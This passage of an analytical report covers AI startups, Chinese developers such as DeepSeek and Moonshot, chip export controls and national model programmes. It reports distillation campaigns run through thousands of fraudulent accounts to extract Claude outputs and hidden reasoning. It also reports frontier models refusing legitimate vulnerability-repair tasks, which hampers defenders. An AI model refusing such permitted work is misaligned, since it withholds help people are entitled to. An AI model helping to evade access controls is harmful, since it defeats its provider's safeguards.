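Because researchers can change employers freely, larger companies have been able to hire founders away from these startups. Meta reportedly considered buying both SSI and Thinking Machines, but the talks failed. It then hired Gross, an SSI co-founder who left in June 2025, and Andrew Tulloch, a Thinking Machines co-founder who had left by October. In January 2026, OpenAI hired two more Thinking Machines co-founders, Luke Metz and Barret Zoph, who had been the startup's chief technology officer. H Company, a French startup founded by former DeepMind staff, raised $220 million and lost three of its five co-founders, according to the technology news site Verdict.

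Hiring people away from a startup can be a cheap way for a larger company to weaken a competitor and learn what it has been working on. The damage to the startup varies. Thinking Machines released Inkling six months after Zoph and Metz left, so the remaining team must have kept enough of the knowledge. But it has continued to lose leading engineers to companies that pay more, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), a Russian news item based on a Business Insider report. xAI had lost half of its twelve founders by February 2026, a year after Grok 3 took first place. A startup is probably most vulnerable early on, when a few people hold most of its knowledge.

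### Valuations without products

SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion to $32 billion in about seven months, though it had no product for sale at either valuation. Discovery Loop reportedly sought money at a valuation of $50 billion only weeks after seeking one of about $10 billion, according to Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*. It did not disclose the valuation at which it closed its $1.2 billion round. The Economist counted 29 neolabs, of which fewer than 35%, or at most ten, had a commercial product.

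These prices are weak evidence that the companies will reach the frontier. An investor who thought SSI had a 5% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion and a 95% chance of becoming worth nothing could consider $32 billion a reasonable price, even though the company would probably fail.

Some investors also have other reasons to invest. In September 2026, Thinking Machines was discussing a round of $5 billion to $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half, as Dina reported in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026). The valuation was about $40 billion, and the deal was close but not final in early November. Some of Nvidia's money could return to it as chip sales, as with its larger investments.

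### Dependence on other companies' chips

A new developer can rarely afford its own data centre, so it usually rents computing power. xAI rented chips from Oracle before building a site in Memphis with 100,000 chips, where it trained Grok 3. Few startups could raise the money to copy that. In March 2026, Thinking Machines agreed with Nvidia to deploy a gigawatt of its next-generation chips. That much power could run several hundred thousand chips, a large commitment for a company with about 200 employees and, as far as is publicly known, little revenue.

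Renting servers exposes a startup to price changes, which can help or hurt. In early December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news aggregator, listed a report by The Information that rental rates were falling as sellers cleared their stocks of servers. Amit Jain, head of the video-model company Luma AI, called this a "welcome correction" for neolabs.

Alphabet is an investor in Discovery Loop and its cloud partner, but it may also be a competitor, because its own Gemini team is trying to build better models than any startup. Alphabet will share in the profits if Dean succeeds, but when chips are scarce it will have to choose between his experiments and Google's own.

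## Chinese developers

Chinese startups rent much of their computing power, often from data centres abroad that use American chips. Since November 2026, many of those data centres have needed a US government licence to keep serving these startups. By then Chinese developers had come fairly close to the American leaders. Moonshot AI, for example, released a model in July 2026 that ranked third on the Intelligence Index.

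### Three waves of entry

The first large Chinese language models appeared about a year after GPT-3. In April 2021, Huawei, which makes phones and network equipment, announced PanGu-α, a 200-billion-parameter model it had trained on 2,048 of its own processors. Two months later, the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. Baidu and Alibaba also built very large models that year.

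Large parameter counts made some Chinese models sound better than they were. Alibaba trained a 10-trillion-parameter version of its M6 model in about ten days on 512 chips, using less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3. GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and its spin-off Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) released in August 2022, was a more serious attempt. It had 130 billion parameters and was trained on about 400 billion tokens, which by the compute rule took 3.1 × 10^23 operations, almost exactly as many as GPT-3. A Chinese startup had therefore helped train a model at GPT-3's scale before ChatGPT was released.

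ChatGPT started the second wave. OpenAI didn't offer it in China, which left the market open to local companies. Baidu launched Ernie Bot in March 2023, Alibaba followed in April, and ByteDance and Tencent released chatbots later that year. Yang Zhilin, who had worked on earlier Chinese language models, founded Moonshot in March. By May, Chinese state research institutes had counted 79 large language models. Most never came near the frontier, and some of their developers later stopped training large models.

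DeepSeek was also founded in 2023, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, already had hardware through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he ran that used AI to trade shares. According to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), the fund had spent about 200 million yuan on a computer with 1,100 processors and then 1 billion yuan on one with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The article put the cost of starting work on large models at 50 million yuan (about $7 million) and of one training run at about 10 million yuan, both of which High-Flyer could easily afford.

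The third wave was open-weight models that came near the frontier. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and MiniMax's M2 followed later in 2025. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, released its first MiMo model in April 2025. Giving away the weights helped these companies reach foreign customers who would not have sent their data to a server in China.

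| Developer | Model or product that marked its entry | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | ERNIE 3.0 Titan, 2021 | Baidu, mainly from search advertising |
| Alibaba | M6, 2021 | Alibaba, from online shopping and cloud computing |
| Tencent | Hunyuan, 2022 | Tencent, from games, advertising and payments |
| Zhipu | GLM-130B, 2022 | Alibaba, Tencent, venture funds, city governments and, since January 2026, stock-market investors |
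| ByteDance | Doubao, 2023 | ByteDance, from Douyin and TikTok |
| MiniMax | Its first chat models, 2022–23 | Alibaba, Tencent, the games company miHoYo and, since January 2026, stock-market investors |
| Moonshot | Kimi, 2023 | Alibaba, Tencent and venture funds |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM, 2023 | Liang and High-Flyer until 2026, then outside investors as well |
| Xiaomi | MiMo, 2025 | Xiaomi, from phones, appliances and cars |

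Alibaba and Tencent have invested in several startups that compete with their own models, much as Microsoft and Amazon did with OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek refused outside money the longest. The Information reported that DeepSeek decided to raise funds after being alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model. The round closed in June 2026 and raised $7 billion at a valuation of roughly $50 billion (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). The investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a national fund for the AI industry. Liang put in 40% of the money, according to The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology.

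The newsletter also translated part of a leaked transcript of a May meeting between Liang and prospective investors. In it, Liang says the government won't give him a cent, which is hard to reconcile with the national fund's investment a month later. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. If it is, Liang thought that China had far too many companies building base models and that only three or four would remain in real competition.

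### How V3 and R1 worked

V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain one block that processes every token and 256 specialised blocks, from which a small router picks eight for each token. If the router keeps picking the same few blocks, the chips that hold them have too much work while others wait. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the loss, but the penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each block a bonus in the router's ranking, which the training program lowered for overused blocks and raised for underused ones.

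DeepSeek saved computing and memory in other ways too. V3 does most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which is faster. It also compresses the data it stores about every earlier token while it writes, so each chip can serve more users. Because export rules limited DeepSeek to H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, its engineers arranged the work so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time.

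R1 is V3's base model with much more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first tried training on maths and coding problems with almost no worked examples, using automatic checks of the answers. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the program gives answer *i* a score of

*A*_i = (*r*_i − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

where *r* is the reward from the check. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answers score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The program then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. Older methods often needed a second large network to judge how well an answer was going, and this one doesn't.

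In DeepSeek's original report, the model's score on a hard American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training. It learned to write long chains of reasoning and to go back over its mistakes, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to help build a set of about 800,000 examples. It then fine-tuned the base model on that set and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

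DeepSeek published all this along with the weights. This gave newcomers part of what the scaling papers had left out, although DeepSeek did not release its training data or much of its code.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips and used about 2.79 million chip-hours, which would have taken about 57 days if all of them ran continuously. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

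The figure covers V3's pretraining and short post-training. It excludes earlier research and experiments on the design and data, as DeepSeek explained in its paper. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. R1's later reinforcement learning cost about $294,000 in computing, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). The 10,000 A100 chips that High-Flyer already owned had cost about 25 times as much as the V3 run.

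Fortune (2025) noted that some people doubted the claim, but the number of chip-hours, at least, is plausible. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the compute rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Spread over the pretraining chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly a third of an H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model is a good comparison because it was trained on a similar amount of text. Taboga cites a Stanford estimate of $170 million for its computing, about 30 times DeepSeek's figure. But Meta reported 30.8 million chip-hours, which at DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour would cost $62 million, only 11 times as much. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, about 11 times the 37 billion that DeepSeek's model uses. So nearly all of the difference in chip-hours came from using fewer parameters per token,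 and DeepSeek did about as much computation per chip-hour as Meta.

DeepSeek's total number of chips is less clear. The chief executive of Scale AI claimed 50,000. A Chinese discussion translated by ChinaTalk called this wrong and suggested 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s. Either number would have allowed many experiments besides the final run.

### Two market shocks

DeepSeek published the V3 cost figure in late December 2024, and investors mostly ignored it. They reacted a month later, after R1 came out and DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Taboga compared that episode with the days around the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

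| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| American semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |

DeepSeek's R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, whereas OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. In January 2025 investors worried that if good models had become that cheap to train and run, developers would need far fewer chips and technology companies' plans for data centres were much too large.

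That worry has been wrong so far. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Lower prices encouraged people to use more AI, and reasoning models need many more tokens per answer. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, weekly usage grew from about 0.5 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from four leading American developers fell from 64% to 23%, although usage of those models grew nearly forty times.

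Kimi K3's costs were less surprising. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 used many tokens, so running it through the Intelligence Index cost $2,437, only 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared.

Moonshot's Chinese rivals had the largest losses this time. Before K3, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model, and selling models was most of its business. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they have many other sources of income, and their shares barely moved. Taboga interprets this as investors seeing one more credible supplier at an existing price. That is plausible but hard to establish with confidence, because semiconductor shares were already falling that week, companies were reporting earnings,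 and the conflict between the United States and Iran had flared up again.

Within days of K3's release, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them.

### Too few chips

Nvidia had about 90% of China's market for AI chips before the United States began restricting exports in October 2022. Huawei makes the main domestic alternative. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total of about 23 million.

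The main bottleneck for Huawei's AI chips is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. In 2025 Huawei relied largely on foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026. About half of Huawei's chips this year use a slower kind of memory and are suited to only part of the work of answering users. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

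Huawei's chips have also been harder to train on. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on them but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its offices, according to a Financial Times report summarised in eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. It used Huawei's chips for some of the training of DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* notes that nobody has said which stage.

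In the leaked transcript, Liang says he needed 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model and Huawei could give him only 16,000. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* puts Huawei's expected capacity for the year at 750,000, shared among all Chinese AI companies, so Liang wanted more than a quarter of it. He thought the shortage would last at least three years.

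The 200,000 chips were for a particular model, one with about 800 billion active parameters, according to OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. Liang said about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would do the same job. He also said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 chips of Nvidia's H generation. If it trained such a model on 30 trillion tokens and ran each chip as efficiently as it had for V3, the run would take

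(6 × 800 × 10^9 × 30 × 10^12) / (20,000 × 340 × 10^12) ≈ 21 million seconds,

or about eight months, with no chips left for experiments or customers. The 30 trillion tokens are an assumption, and Liang's own figures remain unconfirmed. But the calculation shows why a company that trained V3 so cheaply could still be badly short of chips.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import Nvidia's best chips can try to rent them in another country. An American rule from October 2023 banned exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it didn't expressly address renting out the chips' computing power. Many companies assumed the rule didn't cover this, and data centres spread quickly through Southeast Asia, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said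 in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that by January 2025, ByteDance was one of the largest customers of several American cloud companies, and Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of capacity in a few years.

The US Commerce Department closed most of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" from controlled chips. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also adds up capacity across linked data centres, and exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,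 Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

DeepSeek could have repeated its V3 training run on 750 chips in about five months. That many chips would be very slow for training the models Chinese developers now want to build. Zhipu, for example, designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters.

VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training chips and prefers foreign suppliers. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, its major releases could come 12 months or more apart instead of six. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. The Business Times' version of the story,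 *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, says that Moonshot is looking for computing in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas data centres. DeepSeek and Zhipu have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips.

### The dispute over distillation

American developers say that Chinese rivals have trained on their models' outputs without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. In September it reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt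 to people associated with Moonshot.

After K3's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described distillation as stealing. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had almost certainly trained K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand. If so, distillation and access to American chips both contributed to the result, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

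Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. This addresses the claim that distillation explains K3's performance, but Moonshot has not said whether the training data included any of Claude's outputs. When OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in 2025, DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, though ordinary web pages in its data could contain text generated by OpenAI's models.

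Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, corporate documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from American models' answers, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026).

Distillation could help more with post-training than with pretraining. If each of Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 17 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of V3's pretraining data and too few to replace pretraining. But DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples, so 3.4 million good ones could be a very valuable post-training set. Liang reportedly told investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, because good annotation costs as much in China as in the United States. Answers from a better model could replace some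 of that work, which makes it cheaper to follow a leader.

Taboga gives a reason to doubt that copying a teacher model's answers is enough for long tasks. If an imitator has a chance *ε* of going wrong at each of *T* steps, its chance of making at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*. With a 1% chance per step and 100 steps, that is 63%. The imitator may not know how to recover, because it has mostly seen examples where the teacher did well. However, a developer can teach recovery with its own reinforcement learning after distillation, so the argument applies only to relying on distillation alone.

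The best evidence that distillation contributed is that two Chinese developers reportedly slowed down when it became harder. One source told Reuters that better defences against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which had been planned for November. Another said that Moonshot had also slowed down and had started distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Both sources were anonymous, and neither quantified distillation's contribution. Still, if distillation had made little difference, losing access to two teachers should not have delayed the work much.

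### How far behind

Estimates for late 2026 range from about three to nine months.

| Lag | Who estimated it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models behind the frontier |
| 6–7 months | Epoch AI | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 behind Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 7 months | Epoch AI | Average for Chinese models since 2023 |
| Up to 9 months | Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Projection if the limits on distillation slow Chinese developers further |

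The first, second and fourth estimates come from Tom's Hardware. The nine-month figure is the weakest of the four because Tom's Hardware gives no source or calculation for it. Mozilla's estimate covers open-weight models from any country. Most of the best ones are Chinese, but the estimate leaves out Chinese flagships that are closed. It also predates the autumn's American releases.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of benchmark. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared models in three periods, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic, using different benchmarks for each. They found that open-weight models took half as long to catch up in each new period as in the one before. On this view, the gap opens when a leading developer finds something new and closes as others work out how to copy it, so an average over several years can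 hide these changes. They also argue that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A benchmark might show a similar lag for R1 and K3 even though customers would find K3 much more useful.

Release timing alone could produce most of the range. If a developer releases a model every six months, and each one matches what the leader had three months earlier, the developer will be three months behind on release day and nine months behind just before the next release. If the interval grows to a year, as Moonshot fears, the lag will reach 15 months just before each release. Other Chinese developers will release models in between, so the national lag should grow less.

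Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that he expects the gap to widen in the near term. He thinks the defences against distillation will mainly slow updates to existing models, because these updates depend on post-training. He expects the limits on rented computing to hurt the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models more. In the longer term, the switch to domestic chips could leave Chinese developers less exposed to American restrictions. Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can sustain a long training run.

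## National and regional model efforts outside the United States and China

American restrictions have also affected countries that have much better relations with Washington than China does. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both worldwide and called the order disproportionate, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only that week. Officials worried that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*.

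Anthropic has since sold newer versions of Fable, but the episode strengthened the argument for sovereign models, which are built with state backing so that a country or region need not depend on foreign developers. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) described the reaction in Europe as a "wake-up call".

### Why pay for a model you could rent?

Governments were funding models well before June 2026, although losing access is the most obvious worry. In 2024, Canada promised Cohere, a Toronto developer, up to C$240 million for computing, and South Korea started a national model contest in June 2025.

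Security is another reason. Closed models often refuse to look for software vulnerabilities because attackers could use the results, but these refusals also hinder people defending their own systems. Guillaume Lample of Mistral told Journal du Net that customers had complained about this (*Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*). Mistral signed an agreement with France's armed forces ministry in January 2026.

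Language is probably a weaker reason to build a national or regional model than it used to be, since frontier models write good German and Korean. It matters more for small languages such as Romansh, which developers have little commercial incentive to support.

Governments also want jobs and companies at home. In return for Canada's latest investment, Cohere promised at least 1,000 new technical jobs, a Canadian headquarters and C$1.7 billion of spending on computing by 2030, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*.

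These motives fit the idea that ChatGPT drew in rivals. Governments have more reason to fear losing a product once many people use it, and most of the public money came after ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. But Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha were both founded in 2019, before ChatGPT, so governments were partly backing companies that already existed.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

The simplest way to support a national model is to fund a private company. On 29 October 2026 Canada announced that it would buy a stake in Cohere for up to C$1.6 billion, roughly €1 billion. The government will pay in stages as Cohere meets milestones, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. The government has not disclosed the size of the stake, but the full amount would buy about 4.5% at the Series E valuation of C$35.7 billion.

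Canada's investment in Cohere is part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, is leading the round, and other investors include Nvidia and a fund owned by Saudi Aramco. Much of Cohere's capital is therefore foreign, although the company is "sovereign" in where it is based and where it runs its models.

Cohere sells mainly to companies and governments that want to run AI on their own machines. Its Command A model, from March 2025, had 111 billion parameters, small enough to run on two high-end chips. Cohere (2026) says it now has 300 customers and will use the new money partly to build computing capacity for "frontier-level enterprise models". Its annual recurring revenue was $240 million in 2025, good for a business of its kind but much smaller than Anthropic's.

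The main European and Canadian models have been well behind the best. In August 2026, South Korea's science ministry said that all four models in its contest had outscored them on the Intelligence Index, according to 이's Korean news report, *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. The lowest of the four scored 31 points, while the world's best model scored 63.

Aleph Alpha had already given up on competing. In late 2023 it announced more than $500 million from Schwarz, Bosch, SAP and others, though part of that was research funding and business commitments rather than equity. Its revenue that year was less than €1 million. In September 2024 it turned to software that lets customers use other developers' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, argued that a purely European language model was no longer a viable business, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. He lost his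 job as chief executive in October 2025 and later left the company.

Cohere agreed to take over Aleph Alpha in April 2026. Aleph Alpha's shareholders were to get about 10% of the combined company, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in CNA's *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe*. The companies signed the final agreement in September, and Marchandon, in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*, reports that Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will concentrate on research. The merger was in its last stages at the end of October. The German government supports it and plans to be a major customer, so it is now backing a shared model from Toronto instead of a German one.

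### Mistral Large 4

Mistral is a national champion in a looser sense, because most of its money is private. France promotes it and buys from it, and the public investment bank Bpifrance has joined some of its funding rounds. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in September 2025. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to install 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips near Paris, according to IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3*. That September it raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion.

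Mistral Large 4, which Mistral released as a preview on 6 October 2026, is the best test of what a developer outside the United States and China can do. It is a mixture of experts with about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which roughly 50 billion are active for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. Mistral trained its previous flagship, the 675-billion-parameter Large 3, on 3,000 older H200 chips, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*.

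Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, 20 points behind Claude Opus 5.5's best score. Artificial Analysis called Large 4 the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. But at least five Chinese open-weight models did better, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

| Model | Index score | Active parameters | Cost per task |
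|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | 42 billion | $0.13 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 45 | 40 billion | $2.01 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 44 | 104 billion | $2.00 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | 18 billion | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | 16 billion | $0.27 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 38 | 49–52 billion | $1.13 |

The comparison with MiMo is the hardest one for Mistral. The two models are about the same size, yet MiMo scored eight points more at about a ninth of the price. (Mistral halved its own price for the launch, which still left Large 4 more than four times as expensive.)

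Large 4 did much better on one cybersecurity test, in which a model has to reproduce a real software flaw and then fix it. It scored 82%, the highest of any model. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, but mostly because they refused the tasks, so their scores don't show what they could do. On another test, where Astra presumably refused less, Astra scored 37% and Large 4 only 16%. Still, a more capable model is of little use to a hospital trying to fix its software if the model refuses the task.

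The preview understates the final model somewhat, because Mistral was still training it. The company planned to release the weights on 27 October. IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026), published two weeks after that date, describes a licence that lets users download and modify the model but not sell access to it without a commercial agreement. Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice president, told Journal du Net that releasing the weights makes it much harder for anyone to cut off access.

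### Models from state institutes

Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have paid public institutions to train models directly.

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in a public supercomputer. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh. The team also published the training code and instructions for rebuilding the data, which almost no commercial developer does.

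The run took 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the compute rule, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek had used for V3 a year earlier. Yet in the team's own tests of general language understanding, Apertus did about as well as a Llama model of the same size from 2024, and it was much weaker than V3 at maths and programming. This was partly because the Swiss team wanted a transparent model that respected website owners' wishes about their data, rather than one that won on benchmarks.

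The United Arab Emirates started closer to the frontier. In September 2023 the state-funded Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, then one of the best open-weight models. It trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. The Falcon models that followed were much smaller. The largest Falcon 3 model, released in December 2024, had 10 billion parameters.

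Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, has a separate series called K2. It adapted its K2 Think model of September 2025 from Qwen2.5, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, though the Emirates presented K2 Think as a national achievement. For the second version, released in January 2026, the university used a 70-billion-parameter base model that it had trained itself.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea had companies compete for government-provided chips. Entrants had to train their models from scratch and aim for about 95% of the performance of the world's best models. The competition began with five teams, and the government planned to eliminate some in each round until two remained.

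In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, one of the favourites, under the rule about training from scratch because it had fine-tuned existing foreign models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. The ministry also eliminated NC AI. It then offered a vacant place to the eliminated teams and new applicants, but Naver, NC AI and the internet company Kakao all declined. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) quotes an industry insider who said many companies saw little return for the risk. A startup called Motif Technologies eventually took the place.

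By August, Motif had the highest Intelligence Index score of the four remaining teams, at 47, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry eliminated Motif anyway. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and the experts and users who gave the other 60 cared about how useful each model would be in practice. Motif objected, but the other three were still the only teams left in October.

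The ministry said that the gap between the best Korean model and the best in the world had narrowed from 19 index points in January to 16 in August. That is true with Motif included, but it looks rather generous because the best model still in the contest was 26 points behind.

The South Korean government gave each team about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 ‘3파전’* puts the cost of the second batch at 120 billion won (about $90 million) for all three teams. The teams were building large models with few chips. LG's model has 750 billion parameters.

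Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, now says that 1,000 chips per team are too few. The government has therefore proposed a separate frontier programme for 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that most of the money will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and that participating companies must match the government's investment.

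Another 800 billion won is for about 1 trillion tokens of high-quality training data, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). That is roughly $600 per million tokens, about 15 times what OpenAI charges for the same amount of text from GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference could tempt some developers to distil, training their models on another model's output instead.

South Korea's goal has also become more modest. In 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*, an interview in Korean, Ryu calls it unrealistic to try to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. He thinks South Korea could get close to the best Chinese open models. Even that may be hard, because DeepSeek's founder reportedly thought a frontier model needed about 50,000 GB300 chips. If a Vera Rubin chip is twice as fast as a GB300, South Korea's 10,000 would be equivalent to 20,000 GB300s.

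The original contest will continue, with two winners due in February 2027. The National Assembly still has to approve the new budget, and the government hasn't decided who will get the money.

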